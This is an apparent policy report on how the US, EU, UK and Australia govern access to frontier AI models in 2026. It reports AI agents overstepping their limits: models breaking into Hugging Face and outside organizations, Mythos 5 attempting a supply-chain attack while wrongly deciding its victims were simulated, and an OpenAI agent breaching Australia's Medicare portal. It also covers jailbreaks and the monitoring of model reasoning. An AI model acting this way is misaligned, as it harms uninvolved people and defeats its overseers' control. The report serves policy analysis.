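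Michael cited the June order as an example. He said that Anthropic had refused to withdraw a model after the government learned of a jailbreak, and that the model was under export controls within two hours. He promised that the administration would "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue".

This account fits poorly with the legal grounds for the order. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence, while Michael described what happened to a company that would not do what officials asked. Officials may have had both motives. But if the government uses export controls to discipline American companies, users in allied countries can lose a model because of a dispute they have no part in, and no assurance about their own conduct would protect them.

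Michael also cited the old limits on encryption exports as a precedent. The comparison is loose, because the encryption rules were mostly public and applied to every American company that sold strong encryption abroad, whereas the June order was a letter to one company.

The threat would now be easier to carry out. While the order was in force, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so it could collect users' citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer presumes was an attempt to comply. In June the company had to switch both models off for Americans too, and the domestic outcry put pressure on the administration. If Anthropic can sort its users by nationality next time, an order could cut off only foreigners, who can't vote in US elections and have little chance in US courts.

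### The November rule on remote computing

The administration published one formal rule that autumn, but it applies to chips and computing power, not to the use of models. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced it in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI, and the technology is "chips and servers". The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the American chips they can't import.

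The rule took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure the AI Diffusion Rule used for its quotas. That equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay below the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work among several buildings. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

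A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. BIS cited the risk that buyers there would pass the chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore install H100s in a Singapore data center without a license, while a Singaporean competitor needs one.

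All five countries had faced quotas under the AI Diffusion Rule. Poland and Switzerland had too, but the new license requirement does not cover them. BIS seems to have focused more narrowly this time on places where it thinks chips are diverted, and most US allies gained from the change. Thailand and Brazil did not, although the United States designates both as major non-NATO allies.

Under this rule, a bank in Singapore can still send prompts to Claude or GPT without a license. After June, a cautious bank might decide to run an open-weight model on its own servers as a backup that nobody could cut off, but it would now need American permission to import the advanced chips for those servers.

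The same rule removed the classification that BIS had created for model weights. American export regulations therefore cover AI chips in great detail, but the government influences who uses the models through letters to individual companies, private requests and a framework that foreigners can't read.

A Chinese draft of October 16 proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reported that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would also exempt technology that developers have already made public. The AI Diffusion Rule similarly distinguished between holding a model and using it, but the June order did not. If Beijing adopts the draft unchanged, the Frankfurt bank will not need a Chinese export license to use a Chinese company's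 hosted model, though it will have to trust that company with its prompts.

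## How the EU AI Act controls access to models

While the American framework for reviewing new models stayed secret, the European Union was beginning to enforce a published law, the AI Act of 2024, on the same models. The Act lets companies release models in the EU without asking permission, as long as they meet certain duties, but it does not give anyone a right to use a model. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can inspect a model after its release and, in serious cases, make its provider withdraw it from the EU market.

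### Whom the Act binds

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether the company is located in the EU or "in a third country", as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* puts it. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business, even for free. A San Francisco company that sells hosted access to a bank in Frankfurt therefore falls under the Act, even if every server is in Oregon. The law firm Freshfields calls this scope extraterritorial and notes that a foreign provider must appoint an authorized representative inside the EU, a role the Act created.

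The EU, like the United States, regulates companies beyond its borders. But American export law still applies to an item when it moves from one country to another, while the AI Act applies to sales in the EU. If an American company sells a model in both Germany and Brazil, the Act does not restrict which Brazilian customers it can sell to. Within the EU, the Act applies in the same way whatever the users' nationality.

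The Act excludes military and national security uses. It also excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and that exclusion has become important in the first enforcement cases.

### The duties on general-purpose models

A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Article 53 of the Act's original text, archived in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), requires the provider of such a model to keep technical documentation for regulators, give useful information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk".

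A model poses systemic risk, roughly, if it is as capable as the most advanced models and could do large-scale harm in the EU to health, safety, public security or fundamental rights. Article 51 presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling weights. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of top speed would pass the EU threshold in about three days.

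The computation used to train a model is an imperfect measure of its danger, since a developer can make a small model more capable by training it on a larger model's answers. The Act therefore lets a provider argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and it lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as one that does.

Article 55 also requires providers of these models to test them, including by attacking their safeguards, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay and protect the models and their hardware from intruders. Open-weight models above the threshold are not exempt, whereas the White House's framework covers only closed models.

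### What the Commission can do since August 2, 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, require corrective measures and impose fines, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) explains.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model when documents alone don't show whether the provider is complying, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. When it requests access, it must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing.

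The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out procedures under which evaluators may ask for a model's weights, its source code, the servers that host it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Evaluators may also require the provider to turn off logs that would record their activity.

*Article 93* of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider meet its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request a risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the text doesn't require this for withdrawal, a harsher measure, which only has to meet the general requirement that any request be "necessary and appropriate". EU courts would presumably still expect strong evidence.

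These requests are binding in practice because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. Article 101 of the Act sets the maximum fine for intentional or negligent violations at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

The July 2026 procedures also let the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. A provider might challenge this power in court, because Article 93 does not mention interim measures and the Act authorized the Commission to write only detailed arrangements and safeguards.

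The EU amended the Act in 2026, mostly to give businesses more time. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2, 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). They also banned AI systems that generate nonconsensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, starting December 2, 2026. While the amendments were still being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

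### The code of practice

On July 10, 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains in more detail than the Act how a company should test a model or reduce a risk. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while other companies have to prove compliance some other way.

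The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, and Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and accused the code of "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", but Euronews (2025) noted that the Act applies to Meta anyway. No Chinese developer is on the list, though any that sells a model in the EU has the same legal duties.

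### Enforcement so far

The AI Office prefers to start with technical dialogues with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where they are not sufficient.

The first such case involved OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face during testing that summer and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, Reuters) reports that Commission officials were already talking to both companies on July 31, two days before the new powers began. On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers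 from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then.

On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists it was "high time" for the companies to get their models under control. He added that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

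In early December, Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission is not known to have fined any provider or restricted any model under its new powers.

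Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because both happened during testing. According to Stanciuc, the Commission might argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. That argument seems stronger for models already on sale in Europe, because the Act excludes work done before a model reaches the market. At least one of the OpenAI models was unreleased. The White House's framework reportedly applies before release, so the informal American process may reach further than the European law on this point.

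The AI Office also has few staff. Its model evaluation unit had 36 in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The advocacy group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models. Pour Demain and other organizations also warned EU leaders in an open letter, summarized by Uuk, that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. A unit of 36 will have trouble checking many of those declarations.

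### The Act and the June order compared

| | US order of June 12, 2026 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | The United States, from foreign military intelligence | People and markets in the EU |
| What triggers action | A decision by Commerce that the risk is unacceptable | A breach of duties, or concern about systemic risk |
| Notice | 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account | Usually 10 working days to respond to a measure, and at least 21 days before a fine; less in an emergency |
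| Reasons given | Legal grounds, but no explanation of the danger | The Commission must state its grounds |
| Appeal | Only on narrow grounds, such as the Constitution | EU courts can review the decision and change a fine |
| Treatment of foreigners | All foreign nationals lose access | Nationality is irrelevant; the rules follow the market |
| Speed | Both models off within five hours | No formal proceedings after four months; emergency power untested |

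The 10 working days come from the EU's general product rules, which Springlex's *Article 94* extends to model providers. Before being fined, a provider can also see the documents the Commission relied on. *Article 101* lets the EU's Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

These protections apply only to the provider. A Frankfurt bank that lost access to a model because the Commission withdrew it would struggle to sue, since outsiders can generally challenge an EU decision only if it concerns them directly and individually. In that respect, the bank would be little better off than Anthropic's foreign customers were in June.

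### A bypassed safeguard under both systems

Suppose a security researcher in Lyon finds a prompt that gets a popular American model to write working attack code. The model runs on its developer's servers, and people use it across the United States and Europe.

If the Commerce Department responds as it did in June, the company has to block every foreign user, including the researcher who found the problem. That researcher can then no longer check whether a repair works. Access returns when the US government is satisfied with the repair.

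In the EU, the researcher can tell the company or use the AI Office's complaint tool. Article 55 already requires the company to reduce the risk, so it should act without waiting for an order. It might not have to file a serious-incident report, because the Act limits that term to events that cause actual harm, such as disruption of critical infrastructure, and a laboratory demonstration probably doesn't qualify.

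If the company does nothing, the AI Office opens a dialogue, asks for documents and can then demand access to the model so it can test the bypass itself. If the company offers to add a new filter, as Anthropic did in June, the Commission could make that promise legally binding and close the case. If the company refuses, the Commission could restrict the model in the EU. This would cut off people living there, including Americans, but not EU citizens living elsewhere.

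Commerce imposed and lifted its order in 18 days, but the EU process could easily take months. The ordinary period for hearing the company is two weeks by itself. The model would stay available to defenders and attackers throughout. That is the better result if the bypass is minor, as Anthropic said Amazon's finding was. It could be much worse if the bypass lets amateurs attack a power grid, and the Commission would then have to use its untested emergency power quickly.

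Neither government can fully protect its own people by restricting access. Withdrawing the model from Europe would not stop someone elsewhere from using it against a hospital in Lyon. But companies usually run the same version of a hosted model for all their customers, so if the Commission persuaded the company to repair the flawed safeguard, users elsewhere, including Americans, would benefit too.

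### American objections and European delays

The Trump administration objected to the code of practice as soon as companies began to sign it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the administration accused the Commission of forcing American firms to join. Companies could refuse, as Meta did, but Bertuzzi also reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines than companies that refused.

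The larger threats mainly concerned other European rules, on social media, online competition and digital taxes. On August 25, 2025, President Trump threatened to impose new tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory and to restrict exports of American technology and chips to them. That December, the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral among the possible targets. A week later, the State Department barred former EU commissioner Thierry Breton, a leading figure behind those rules, from entering the country.

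The threat to restrict chip exports is the most relevant to AI. It meant that an ally could lose access to American technology because of how it regulated American companies, even if nobody considered it a security risk.

The Commission answered that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate its own market and that its rules apply equally to every company that sells there. This accurately describes the AI Act's text, which gives Mistral the same duties as OpenAI if its models meet the same criteria. The burden still falls mostly on American companies because they make most of the models above the threshold, and fines based on worldwide sales count revenue earned outside Europe. American companies can fairly complain about the cost, but this doesn't show that the EU treats them worse than other companies.

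Some American products have reached Europe late or not at all. In 2024 Meta withheld a model that could handle images as well as text, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. Its 2025 license for Llama 4 gave people and companies based in the EU no rights to such models. OpenAI released its video generator, Sora, in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU almost three months later.

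The AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models had not yet taken effect on any of these dates, so they can't have been the direct cause, though companies may have been preparing for them. Meta was in a dispute with European regulators about training AI on people's posts, which makes privacy law a likelier explanation in its case. The effect on European users resembled a mild export control, except that the companies made the decision themselves.

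### When Washington forbids what Brussels requires

In May 2026, while Anthropic was still withholding Claude Mythos from EU institutions, Regnier said that the Commission would make sure it got access "if needed" once its powers began in August (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). The June order could have conflicted with such a demand, but Commerce lifted the order 33 days before those powers took effect, so Anthropic never faced conflicting legal commands from the two governments.

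If the Commission demands to inspect an American model, the first issue will be whether the model is on the EU market. If the developer has never supplied it there, Article 2 of the Act gives the Commission no clear authority over it. A complete US ban on foreign access to a new model would therefore also leave the Commission without a clear legal basis for inspecting it. A limited release is harder to classify. If a few German companies use a model through a program like Project Glasswing, the Commission could argue that the developer has placed it on the market, and the developer could reply that a closed trial with selected partners does not count.

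A sharper conflict could arise over a model that Europeans already use. The AI Office might want the weights, or want to test the model without its safeguards, when the US Commerce Department has sent the developer a letter forbidding both. Inviting Commission officials to inspect the model in San Francisco might not help, because of the deemed-export rules. The developer might also need logs to prove to Washington who had used the model, while the Commission could order it to turn those logs off.

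The developer would almost certainly obey the US government, because a person who willfully violates US export law can be imprisoned for up to 20 years, while a company that violates the AI Act faces a fine. The Commission could still impose that fine. The developer would argue that it had no real choice, but it is unclear how much weight the Court of Justice would give that argument.

Withdrawing the model from the European market would put more pressure on the developer, which might then lobby Washington for a license. But withdrawal would also cut off European users, as the June order did, and this time their own regulator would be responsible. The Commission would probably hesitate to take this step unless the model seemed dangerous enough to withdraw anyway.

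European law offers little help in forcing developers to provide models that US controls restrict. The EU's 1996 "blocking statute" forbids European companies to comply with a list of American laws, but the list was written for sanctions on countries such as Cuba and Iran. Even if the EU added US export controls on AI to the list, the statute would apply only to a developer's European subsidiary, which may have no copy of the model to hand over.

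Other solutions would be more practical. The developer could apply for an export license for the Commission, which the US government might grant more readily than a general exemption for Europeans. The Commission could also appoint American experts to test the model in the United States, so that no foreigner would have access to it. The experts would have to be independent of the developer, and the July procedures require the Commission to consider any contracts between the two over at least the previous 12 months, which could be an obstacle for evaluators who already work for the big AI companies. The experts' report to the Commission might also need a license if it explained in detail how to carry out an attack.

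## Joint safety testing and the dispute over Britain's institute

Britain has no law like the EU AI Act and can't order an American company to hand over a model, so its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests unreleased American models only with the companies' permission. In September 2026 the White House was asking two of these companies to hold back their new models.

### From Bletchley Park to a network of institutes

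In November 2023 the British government hosted ministers and AI executives at a summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced models. A smaller group of governments and developers agreed that governments should help test such models before and after release. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute (AISI) the same month, and the US Commerce Department announced its own institute.

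The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together. That August the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before release. Late in the year the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

AISI has since become the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and observers expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. But it kept testing models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that CAISI had added agreements with Google DeepMind,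 Microsoft and xAI, and that officials had reportedly pushed out one director, a former Anthropic employee, after four days.

In June 2026 officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while they carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI was expected to keep testing and sharing results inside the government.

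Both institutes also belong to the international network of such bodies that first met in November 2024. Its members have run exercises in which several institutes test the same publicly available model and compare results, for instance to see whether its safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and made Britain its coordinator. The network helps institutes improve their methods, but membership doesn't entitle them to unreleased models, for which each institute has to reach its own agreement with a developer.

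### How a pre-release test works

Before a test, a developer gives the institute's staff access to a nearly finished model. The weights usually stay on the developer's servers, and the testers send prompts over the internet as customers do. But they may get a version that customers never see. When AISI tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, key cyber safeguards were off. Testing without safeguards shows what an attacker could do after bypassing them, but the testers also need the ordinary version to find out how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

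No British law sets how long AISI gets to test a model. In the United States, the executive order of June 2 allows the government up to 30 days, and an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90. The length matters because testers need time to learn how to get the best performance out of a new model. Testers who can't get it to write a working attack in three days might succeed in ten.

Next, the testers give the model tasks and compare its results with those of earlier models. In the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the institutes tested biology, hacking, software development and safeguards, each using its own tasks. On hacking, the US institute used public challenges and found the model about level with the best comparison model. The UK institute used mostly private challenges and found it somewhat better than the comparison models at the easier ones. Both institutes got past the model's safeguards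 in most cases, using publicly available jailbreaks.

The developer usually hears the results first and decides what to fix. AISI can't delay a release, and it doesn't certify models as safe. The public may learn the results later from the institute or from the system card, a report the developer publishes with a new model. With CAISI's reviews on hold, AISI's reports became a more important source for anyone outside the US government.

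### What British testers found in Mythos 5

The best documented example of what a second government can add comes from an AISI hacking evaluation that went wrong in July 2026. During the test, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation.

AISI's researchers then rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation to find out why. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

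This finding matters for anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behavior in a test as important evidence of a failure, even when the model's reasoning includes "this is only a test" and a developer may be tempted to dismiss the result. A developer could have made this finding in its own model, but AISI could run the same experiment on several companies' models and had no product to sell.

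The case is an imperfect argument for pre-release testing by allies. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to selected partners in June, so AISI did not catch the problem before anyone used the model. The test also put outsiders at risk, as a skeptical American official could fairly point out. But Anthropic and OpenAI had similar accidents in their own testing that summer, so it would be odd to hold this against AISI alone.

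### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

In early September Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was available only to a set of US organizations and that it was coordinating with the US government to add "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible".

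The timing looked suspicious because AISI had just reported on Mythos 5's misbehavior. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted on September 9 that Anthropic had not explained the exclusion or linked it to those findings.

A better explanation appeared two weeks later, on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

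A senior administration official told Politico that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official added that the developers are American and that the White House had applied the same policy to every new frontier model.

The claim about every new model is hard to reconcile with AISI's role in testing Claude Fable 5 before its release in June. Anthropic mentioned that role publicly without any known objection from the White House. The official may have meant a policy that began with the secret review framework of August. The date of the request is also uncertain. Some later reports place it in late September and say it prompted Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic had already done so by September 9. If the request was the cause, officials must have made it at least two weeks before Politico found out.

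Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on September 22. According to Kelly, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Also on September 22, President Trump met Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Keir Starmer as British prime minister, at the United Nations in New York.

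### Britain's response and the reversal

The British government mostly worked in private, as it had in June when it asked for an exemption from the order against Anthropic. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied the administration.

This time the lobbying succeeded. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request. AISI would again get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would keep testing models before release and said Britain had worked closely with the US to achieve this. He partly credited a recent AI summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles.

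Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country "reliant on someone else's technology" should be realistic about how permanent any outcome is.

He had good reason for caution, because an official request had interrupted the testing and another could do so again without any change in the law. The American side also said much less about the reversal than the British did. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' questions about it, The Straits Times reported. AISI published its investigation of Mythos 5 on October 23, which suggests that Washington was not trying to keep AISI's findings from the public. But Mythos 5 was an older model, and it is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1, or had later models such as Claude Fable 5.2 before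 their release.

AISI missed at least two rounds of testing in about a month. It could still use Opus 5.5 as an ordinary customer after September 22, but customers don't get a version without safeguards, and by then attackers could use the model too.

### Testing in turn or side by side

Suppose a company finishes a model on March 1 and plans to release it on April 1. The US government takes its full 30 days, until March 30. If AISI has to wait for that, it gets the model on March 31, one day before release. If both start on March 1, each has a month, and the company has three weeks to fix a flaw that AISI finds on March 10.

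The company could instead postpone the release to give AISI a month to test as well, but few companies would let their competitors get that far ahead. So if a rule requires Americans to test first, they tend to be the only ones who test before release, unless the US review finishes early.

Washington's security argument is strongest for a model like Mythos 5.1. If a model can find unknown flaws, each additional group of users is another place from which access, or a list of flaws, could leak. It makes sense for US agencies to want their own systems repaired before that happens. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. That is a reason to worry about leaks in general, but when the weights stay on the company's servers during a British test, the theft he describes would most likely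 happen at the company.

The argument is much weaker for Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models. Their makers were about to launch them, so withholding them from AISI could protect American systems for a few weeks at most. Withholding them also meant Britain's testers had no chance to find problems before customers did.

It is also reasonable for American officials to learn of a danger first, because their government may have to act on it. The US government would get much of the blame if an American model caused a disaster, and the June order against Anthropic showed that it has ways to make an American company withdraw a product. Britain has no comparable power over those companies. Requiring AISI to share serious findings with CAISI at once could give American officials this early notice without making AISI wait to look for dangers.

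Secrecy is a good reason to show the classified American hacking test to as few people as possible, but AISI has its own tests and doesn't need to see that one. Britain is also a Five Eyes intelligence partner, so anyone with a general worry about British discretion would need to explain why.

Part of the administration's objection may have been political. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian report on the reversal, notes that Trump had said "globalist" organizations should not interfere in the development of American models. AISI is part of a national government, but Burnham had promised at the UN to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue common international safety standards. Trump thinks American developers should largely police themselves. If the administration expected AISI's findings to support rules it opposed,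 it had a reason to keep AISI out that was unrelated to leaks.

The main arguments for parallel testing are that it saves time and adds a different set of tests. The 2024 joint tests showed that two institutes can examine the same unreleased model without a known leak, and the two hacking results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed that their conclusions can differ. The models were much less dangerous then, so this is only modest evidence about Mythos 5.1. Still, the administration gave up its request within weeks, which suggests it did not consider British testing a serious danger.

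### The Medicare breach

Allies also depend on American companies to tell them when something goes wrong. In 2026 Australia found out how slowly that could happen.

In June OpenAI used an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on June 19, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed these events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

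OpenAI found the breach in August, while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. OpenAI wrote that it had seen no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the message the following afternoon.

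| Who did not know | Period (Australian time) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Australia | June 19 to about August 12 | About 54 days |
| Australia | About August 12 to September 10 | About 29 days |
| The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | September 10 to 19 | 9 days |

The middle row concerns cooperation, because OpenAI knew about the breach and Australia did not. Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman in early September and said Altman did not mention the breach, according to a Guardian report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Altman may not have known about it.

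OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon also agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It had also apologized, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), for the unauthorized access and for how it handled the incident.

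No rule seems to have required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reports that new Australian laws made firms disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, and that the government might also require AI companies to report breaches by their own products. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's notice inadequate. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines, which suggests that OpenAI had not missed an existing deadline.

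American access controls played no known part in the delay. OpenAI could have written to the Australian government in August without US permission. Earlier testing by AISI or CAISI would probably not have prevented the breach either, because the agent was running inside the company during training and evaluation, before outside testers would normally see a model. The episode better illustrates the lack of an agreed channel for warnings. Australia had an AI safety institute and belonged to the international network, yet the warning went to a public inbox, and the institute heard about it nine days later.

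On November 10 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The review itself created no duty to report and set no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government also plans to create an AI safety regulator and to make AI companies report hacks (Stanciuc, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting.

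The United States moved in the same direction on October 9, when Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. If those reports go only to American officials, allies will still depend on Washington to pass them on. Australia's planned law, which the government wants to introduce in 2027, could give it the right to receive reports directly. But to cover another case like the Medicare breach, the law would have to apply to a San Francisco company whose agent is still in internal testing, and it is doubtful that even the EU AI Act does that.

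## The push for sovereign AI in Europe and other allied countries

Australia's planned reporting law would help its government learn what an American company's model had done, but it wouldn't keep the model running if Washington ordered the company to switch it off. To guard against that, allied governments are paying for their own computers and models, and the EU is considering new limits on which cloud services its public bodies may buy. Most of these plans predate the June 2026 order against Anthropic, and the European ones grew partly out of a long dispute about access to data.

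### Access to data and control of the service

Data sovereignty depends on which country's laws apply to stored data. AI sovereignty means that a state can run the AI it depends on and no other state can cut off its access. A buyer can have either one without the other.

Suppose a hospital in Lyon keeps patient records on its own servers and sends questions without patient data to a hosted American model. American investigators can't get the records from the model's provider, but the hospital loses the model if the provider switches it off. If the hospital instead runs a downloaded model on servers in Paris rented from an American cloud company, nobody can take back the model. But the cloud company might have to hand over the records, and it could stop renting out the servers, which would force the hospital to restart the model elsewhere.

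Keeping data in Europe gives less protection than it seems to, because of the CLOUD Act. Congress passed the law in March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to hand over emails stored in Ireland. A provider under US jurisdiction must now disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored, if investigators have a warrant or another valid order. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft France's legal director, Anton Carniaux, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval. He said under oath that he could not, and added that such a transfer had never happened.

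The EU's Court of Justice had already objected to American intelligence surveillance. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained that Facebook was sending his data to the United States. In 2015 the court struck down the arrangement that allowed such transfers. In 2020 it struck down the replacement because US law did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective remedy. Companies have used a third arrangement, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, since 2023.

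None of this lets Washington stop a service or helps Europeans keep access to one. The introduction to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) acknowledges this gap, explaining that the Data Privacy Framework covers data transfers, while sovereignty also concerns "operational autonomy".

### The court prosecutor's email

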